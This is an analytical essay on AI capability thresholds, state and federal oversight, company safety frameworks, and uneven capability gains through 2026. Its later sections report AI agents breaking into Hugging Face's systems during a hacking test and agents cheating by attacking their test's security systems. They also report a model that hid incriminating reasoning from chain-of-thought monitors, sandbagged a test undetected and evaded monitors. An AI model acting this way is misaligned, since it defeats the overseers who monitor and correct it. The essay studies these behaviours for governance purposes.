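None of the states indexed either threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and recommend changes to the legislature. It has to consider whether developers could tell before training that a definition would cover them, and whether outsiders could verify it. The department accepted public comments for its first review until June 2026. New York's first report with recommended updates is due in 2028, and Illinois's in 2029.

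In all three states only the legislature can change the thresholds, so updating them could take longer than in the EU, where the Commission can do it by delegated act. New York does let its regulator, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, add reporting and publication requirements without a new law.

The federal government could also override the states. In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws as targets for federal challenge, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. But a president can't repeal a state statute, which takes an act of Congress, a court ruling or a vote in the state. Illinois passed its law despite the administration's opposition. DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have drafted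 a bill that would have the federal government license the auditors of large developers.

### The voluntary framework of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump made his own attempt at a federal threshold by signing *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".

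The order then describes a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with the government. One clause rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence or approval process.

In principle, the trigger is better than the state thresholds because it measures a model's ability, not the computing power behind it. But the test is secret, so a developer can't work out whether its model passes the threshold, and the order requires no action if it does. Olaizola Rosenblat argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that the order created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law journal,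 Trump probably could not have done so alone. A compulsory permit would have needed a new law from Congress or an existing law that allowed it, and the order cites no such law.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The government's first big intervention came ten days later and did not use the framework. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the AI company Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that barred all foreign nationals from using the company's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026).

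The department acted under export controls, which normally restrict what companies can send abroad. Under US rules, giving a foreigner inside the country access to controlled technology can also count as an export. The directive therefore covered foreign nationals in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

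Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company believed the concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which someone asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

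The risk consultancy RANE (2026) gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon had reportedly shown the administration a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and the White House feared that China could use it. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and neither account is enough to establish how serious it was.

The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted by Willison (2026), and the company began restoring access the next day.

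By then the government had intervened again. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of organisations the government had vetted. A separate RANE analysis (2026) reported that the company did not want this to become "the long-term default" but considered it the best route to wider access. In July, a CNBC story republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding which companies could use new models early, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases.

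The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. In October, the legal publication Lawfare ran a similar analysis. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it.

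The label describes the results better than it describes the law. OpenAI did not need a licence to release GPT-5.6, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight, which must have made the government's request harder to refuse.

### Could a rule have reacted to the jailbreak?

The best argument for discretion is that no existing rule would have triggered any action on June 12. The discovery of the jailbreak did not change Fable 5's training compute. California's SB 53 was in force but would not have required an incident report for a jailbreak that had hurt nobody. The classified test was not due until August. Even if it had been ready, it would have measured the model's capabilities, not how easily users could get past its safeguards. Its only consequence would have been an invitation to share the model before release.

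Whoever writes a rule has to anticipate the danger, and this danger came from a specific weakness in one product. An official could stop access within hours of deciding to and restore it when the concern had passed. The controls lasted 18 days, whereas a model above the EU's threshold seems to keep its extra duties indefinitely.

Secrecy can also be useful. Developers can't train a model to score just below a threshold they don't know, and the government can act on intelligence it could not publish in a regulation.

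These advantages depend on officials being right. Removing a product used by hundreds of millions of people may have prevented attacks if the jailbreak was as serious as it appears from RANE's account, but it was needless if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic maintains. The models have since returned, which could be because the government discovered a mistake or because Anthropic fixed a real problem. The government has not published evidence that would let outsiders tell which.

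### Opaque, uneven or absent

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but it argues that this decision could not work as a general standard. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases. Officials applied that standard to one company, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although, by Anthropic's account, it could find the same flaws.

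That leaves room for suspicion about motives. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action arbitrary and suspects that it had more to do with the administration's long feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models than with fear of Fable 5. Nobody has proved this. If a published rule had required the withdrawal, Anthropic's relations with the White House would not have mattered, and the company could have checked the decision against the rule.

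Uncertainty also harms other companies. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes repeated interventions in individual companies without clear rules. The industry had welcomed Trump's hands-off promises, but some people in it now miss Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). A company can budget for a reporting duty, but it can't easily plan for a letter that might arrive on a Friday evening. Developers may also become less willing to tell officials about weaknesses in their models if they could lose a product as a result.

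Discretion fails least visibly when officials don't use it. Between the revocation of Biden's order and June 2026, the federal government had no general requirement for developers to report large training runs, and no obligation to respond to any particular capability. The administration that withdrew Fable 5 could ignore a more dangerous model from a company it favoured. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, for example, had the power to act in 2022 but did too little.

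Congress could keep an emergency power and limit its abuse by making each order expire. A withdrawal order could lapse after 14 days unless the Commerce Department gave the developer specific reasons, in confidence if necessary, that a court could review. Under that rule, the department could still have acted within hours on June 12, but by June 26 it would have had to explain the danger to Anthropic or let the models return.

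## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the state laws automatically make a developer stop training a model that has become dangerous. Some developers voluntarily promised to stop. Anthropic's safety framework once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, but in February 2026 the company replaced this with a much narrower commitment. OpenAI's framework still calls for a halt at its highest danger level. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model that had reached that level.

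### The if-then form

The idea behind these frameworks is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky helped to develop in 2023 and set out in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying the model's release or development until they are.

His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if", or tripwire, is that the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the model's parameters, or weights, where terrorists are highly unlikely to get hold of them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, so the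 first safeguard does little without the second. A developer that can't provide both should not even keep such a model, which probably means pausing development as its models approach the tripwire.

In the ideal test for this tripwire, researchers would give novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group. Nobody could run that experiment, and a safer version, which uses a harmless microbe that poses similar laboratory problems, is slow and expensive. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of the AI to find out where novices need the most help, and then test models on those steps. Most tests in 2024 were simpler still and consisted of questions about biology or chemistry.

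The simple tests are easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, as long as the testers got its best performance out of it. Passing them doesn't show that a model is close, partly because it may only have memorised the answers. Once models improve enough to pass, the company has to act without knowing whether they have reached the tripwire. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards apply once a dangerous ability seems near.

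### What the companies measure, and who decides

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third concerns AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage its work with catastrophic results. The fourth concerns automated research. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

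The research threshold is the most precise. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI's own contribution, and seems likely to accelerate further. If improvements in computing power and algorithms normally equalled a ninefold increase in compute each year, a year at double speed would equal an 81-fold increase.

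In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet this second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The test therefore depends on the actual pace of progress, which can fall as well as rise, rather than on what a finished model can do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets from start to finish. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

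Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds below them to give early warning. The first version, from 2024, left the company to choose safeguards case by case, as the Carnegie Endowment paper explains. The third version, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the dangers it covers and extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

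At all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic the final decision belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy. At OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which leadership can reject. A board committee oversees the process. OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance, but these are only indicative, and the group makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence.

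| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group | Internal governance councils |
| Strongest stated consequence | Delay, but only in certain competitive situations | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | No general release until a council accepts the safety case |
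| If a rival goes ahead without similar safeguards | No promise to delay | OpenAI may weaken its safeguards but must stay more protective than the rival | Google may decide not to adopt some safeguards |

### How good the safeguards have to be

A capability threshold determines when safeguards must apply, but not how well they must work. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but does not quantify "sufficiently". It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, calls the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor but "totally inadequate". One of its complaints is that the framework generally doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and so commits the company to little.

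A risk threshold would limit the chance of harm itself. Suppose a company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model causes a catastrophic attack. If ten people a year seriously tried to use the model for such an attack, and each had a 1 percent chance of success without safeguards, the expected number of attacks would be 0.1 a year. Safeguards that stop 99 percent of attempts would reduce this to 0.001, still ten times too high, so the company would need safeguards that stop 99.9 percent.

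If a better model raised each attacker's chance of success to 10 percent, the safeguards would have to stop 99.99 percent of attempts. A risk threshold therefore works as a sloped rule, requiring better safeguards with every increase in danger. A capability threshold would treat the two models alike if both fell between it and the next one.

But nobody knows how many people would try. If the number were 100 instead of ten, the first model would also need safeguards that stop 99.99 percent of attempts, and the company could not find out which number was right by testing the model. So Koessler and her co-authors recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those to make decisions.

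Anthropic has moved some way towards a standard based on risk, though without setting a numerical limit. Earlier versions of its policy listed the controls required at each "AI Safety Level" (ASL), but the company came to regard such lists as too rigid for future models. The policy now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophe, but it leaves open what counts as strong.

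### When a rival goes ahead

All three frameworks cover the case where a rival builds an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms the facts, announces the change, and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind has warned in its framework since 2025 that its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

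Under Anthropic's framework, whether the company delays depends on the competition. The commitments below apply once it has, or will soon have, a model above the threshold for automated AI research.

| Competitive situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| There is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
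| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Yes, until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is level or close behind | No |

The policy adds that Anthropic will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

Anthropic's promise lapses when the race is closest and developers have the most reason to cut corners, which is the reverse of how a stabiliser works. Economists call a policy that reinforces a swing procyclical.

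Anthropic argues in its defence that a pause by one company would do little good. If a less careful rival is one month behind, a six-month pause delays the most capable AI by only about a month and then leaves the rival in front for five. Anthropic would also lose some of its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the rival and the government would not react. A leading company that stopped and explained why might persuade others to follow. And if every developer has such a clause, each can cite the others as its reason for continuing.

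### How the promise to stop changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, made the plainest commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes it as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. OpenAI's original framework, published that December, allowed further development only of models rated High or below after taking their safeguards into account. The Carnegie Endowment paper reports that, under Google's 2024 framework, if safeguards were not ready in time, the company would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols".

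OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, requires development of a model that reaches the Critical level to halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Previously, the model had to drop below the Critical level before work could continue. The revised framework also requires those safeguards to be good enough during development. But OpenAI writes the standard and judges whether its own safeguards meet it, so the length of a halt depends largely on how fast the company works.

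In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers, saying that it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. OpenAI also stated that fine-tuned versions of models below the High threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as complaining that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad that it had updated the framework at all.

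Anthropic changed its policy gradually at first, then more abruptly. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. In October 2024 the company kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It also downgraded the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help to a "checkpoint" that leads only to further tests and preparation. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to design the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

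The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each capability level with safeguards that would keep risk acceptable, and that Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not provide them. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second group, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It does promise to maintain its existing protections, set public goals for improving them, and publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) presented these reports as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

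People dispute whether this broke a promise. The person who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

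A company that reserves the right to change a policy does not break it by changing it. But Anthropic's changelog describes the 2024 version as maintaining a commitment "not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, and mentions no exception for when rivals are careless. When the policy changed, anyone who relied on that commitment as a brake lost it, though no law had changed.

Some revisions have loosened Anthropic's policy, but one in April 2026 gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep it to its public mission, the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. Both the trust and the board must now approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky. Changes to the policy itself need the board's approval, but the board only has to consult the trust.

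### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. A model crosses the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it did not conclude that the model had done so.

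From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, and to apply stronger safeguards if they could not. They could not make that case for Opus 4, so the stronger safeguards applied. This is a good way to design a trigger when tests are imprecise, because uncertainty leads to stronger safeguards by default. If the policy had required those safeguards only once someone had proved the danger, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 without them.

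Anthropic had also described the ASL-3 safeguards in advance, so its staff knew what to build. The safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, rewards for outsiders who found jailbreaks, and stronger protection against theft of the weights. The company released the model on the day it activated the safeguards.

But Anthropic had relaxed the security standard eight days earlier. Before May 14, the only insiders the company did not have to protect its weights against were the most sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The revision extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that dangerous users were more likely to rely on a jailbreak than on stolen weights. That may be right, but a standard is a less effective brake if the company can change it just before it applies.

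### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved security. The pause followed an accident during a test of hacking ability, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release, had not been involved.

Soon afterwards, OpenAI tested Astra and got results that it had anticipated in its framework but not fully prepared for. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level.

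| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Pauses any internal work on Astra that does not yet meet stricter security controls |
| August 18 | Reports that its largest planned training run is still on hold, and that it will revise its framework |
| August 28 | Restarts the large training run |
| September 1 | Confirms the Critical rating and judges the safeguards good enough for release |
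| September 3 | Releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The evidence for the rating was strong. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process. In other tests it broke out of a well-protected web browser and took control of the computer running it. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute later supported the rating.

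The framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards, but OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. On August 7 it listed new controls, including isolated test environments, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of all of Astra's tool use, and paused only the work that did not yet meet them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by August 18 some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks were still on hold.

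OpenAI can argue that this complied with the framework. It did not formally rate Astra as Critical until September 1, and by then the safeguards existed. Even if the duty to halt began on August 7, OpenAI announced its new controls that same day. A halt that lasts only until the company has specified its safeguards can therefore end almost immediately. The stricter requirement was that the safeguards work well enough, and OpenAI judged for itself whether they did.

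OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still using the 2025 definition when it confirmed Astra's rating. On August 18 it was only starting to rewrite the framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety* page did not include the new version among its announcements from October 7 to November 9. Anthropic had at least written its ASL-3 standard before it needed it, whereas OpenAI had to design its Critical safeguards after it already had the model.

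OpenAI reported that the restraint still caused great expense and delays to its research. It estimated that the new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference it monitored, which works much like a flat tax on running the models. The monitoring also came with a rule that resembles a circuit breaker and again makes stopping the default when there is uncertainty. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

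The Hugging Face incident, not the Critical threshold, set off the two-week pause in training. The threshold led to the August 7 controls, and the threshold and the incident together led to the longer delay of the largest run.

Outsiders had reason to question whether the safeguards were good enough. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents given very hard hacking tasks could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that the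 absence of failures in its tests did not prove the model was reliable in other settings.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical in cybersecurity. It was the company's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement. At that level the framework requires stronger security but no pause. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that in some tests the new model was even better at evading the monitors than GPT-6 Astra, and doubts that OpenAI has a plan to fix this.

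Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so a model much better at hacking than GPT-6.2 Astra would cross no further threshold. OpenAI would still have to judge that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, but the framework would not require a new halt.

### Who should be the judge

Both companies have good reasons to keep some judgement. Anthropic argues that fixed tests may miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Its experience supports this. Its 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for models that reached a set level of ability to copy themselves, but by 2024 Anthropic had concluded that this level did not justify them. If nobody could have adjusted the rule, models that reached that level would still have needed the safeguards.

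Critics reply that a company bound by a rule should not also decide whether the rule applies. A developer loses revenue with each month of delay and may lose its lead, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. The staff who assess the danger also work for the company. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, a few weeks before the Critical rating. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

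These arguments are compatible, because someone outside the company could make the judgement. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Its policy already requires an outside review in one case, when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the risk report omits important information. But the reviewers can only publish their opinion, not stop a release.

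State laws that fine developers for breaking their own frameworks may not fill the gap, because it is unclear how much of the voluntary policies they cover. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets legal requirements, and said the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond those requirements. If the promise to halt is one of those practices, a state might find it hard to enforce.

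Outside judges can fail too, as Silicon Valley Bank's examiners did. It might be better to let the company's own tests start a pause automatically and require an outside reviewer's agreement to end it. Under that arrangement, OpenAI's finding of August 7 would have stopped work on Astra until someone outside the company had accepted the new safeguards. A slow reviewer could then delay a harmless model for months. Developers would also have a reason to avoid tests that might start a pause, so the tests would need outside supervision too.

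## How evenly AI capability rises: the test record of 2026

A pause that starts when a test finds a dangerous ability does little good if the model is already far past the threshold by then. Taxation may therefore be a poor guide for AI if AI capability jumps more than incomes do. In 2026, some AI skills appeared almost overnight, while broad averages rose fairly steadily and one measure of progress suddenly changed speed. People's incomes also jump, but a tax system has millions of taxpayers, while only a few developers are building the most capable AI.

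### From no successes to no failures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the models try to break into. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a well-defended company. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weakness built in for models to find.

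| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The first releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra were only about ten weeks apart. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

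AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public could not expect the same results. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. These conditions made the test easier than a real attack, but they don't obviously explain why one model always failed and the next always succeeded.

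Another large rise came on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test built from game-like environments that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Two scores eight months apart can't show whether the rise was sudden or merely fast. The same model scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so the software around a model can also greatly affect its score.

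### Is the jump in the model or in the test?

Breaking into a network takes many steps, and AISI counts a run as a success only if the model completes them all. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole attack succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. For an attack with 32 steps, a gradual rise in *p* can therefore produce a steep rise in the success rate.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
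|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

An easier AISI range called The Last Ones has 32 steps. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. By the simple formula, that improvement would require the model's reliability at each step to rise only from 96.3 to 98.4 percent. In practice, steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry the ones it fails. With only ten attempts each, some of the difference may be luck.

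GPT-6 Astra's improvement looks less dramatic on a test that counts separate successes. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular, which evaluated the model with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges (38 percent), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent). That increase is large for one release, but far smaller than a jump from 0 to 100 percent.

Researchers were arguing about how evenly AI capability rises long before 2026. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of the paper's examples, arithmetic, small versions of GPT-3 got almost every sum wrong, and accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

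Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores zero if only an exact answer counts. When they gave partial credit to GPT-3's arithmetic, its scores rose smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities in one large collection of tests occurred under two scoring methods, one of which required an exact match.

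Later work has partly revived the idea of emergent abilities. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction passed a certain quality, even with smoother scoring. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues offered a way to get some warning. They trained weaker models directly on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and could then sometimes predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have it.

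Partial credit matters for forecasting, but the damage can still rise as suddenly as an all-or-nothing score, even if the underlying skill grows smoothly. If stealing data takes 32 steps, an intruder who completes only 31 may never reach it. A regulator therefore needs both kinds of test, one with partial credit to forecast a dangerous capability and one that requires a complete attack to check whether a model already has it.

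### Steady averages

Google DeepMind's internal index of capability has risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that AI research and development as a whole has not accelerated significantly.

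To people outside the company, the same model looked like a large jump. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave it 53 points on the firm's own benchmark index, 23 more than Google's previous model from above the smaller "Flash" class. But Gemini 3.8 Flash had already reached 41, and counting it splits the jump into two, of 11 and 12 points. A company that releases models less often will appear to progress in larger jumps, even if its researchers see steady improvement.

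Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that researchers can compare models from across the industry over several years. The index has risen fairly regularly over the long run, with one important exception, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, including the ECI, and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast.

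The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress in other fields may have been more even.

### How an average hides a sudden gain

Suppose an index averages 50 tests, and a typical new model gains 4 points on each. The next model gains 80 points on a hacking test and 4 on each of the others. The index rises by 5.5 points instead of 4, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation. If the developer had concentrated on hacking and the other 49 tests had gained about 2.4 points each, the index would have risen by the usual 4.

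An index that averages many skills can rise smoothly even if each skill improves in jumps, provided the jumps come at different times. For example, chess might improve sharply in one release, translation in the next and biology in the one after that.

GPT-6 Astra's results show a milder version of this. The model tied with Gemini 4 Argon on Artificial Analysis's index and was only a point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, it came last among the models compared on a hard general-knowledge exam with tools and third on an index of coding agents, but was well ahead of the others in hacking. OpenAI had rated its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. A rule triggered by a general index would have treated Astra much like its rivals.

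General indices can still help a government judge the overall pace of AI. For a specific danger, it needs a test of that danger.

### A measure that changed speed

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record that fits neither a steady rise nor a single jump. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their progress by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training.

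In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how a model's loss is calculated. A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over every token in the test text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

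OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training. From these figures, Cotra and Denain calculated for the evaluation group METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The typical probability given to the correct token grew by about 2 percent a year before the change and has grown by about 17 percent a year since.

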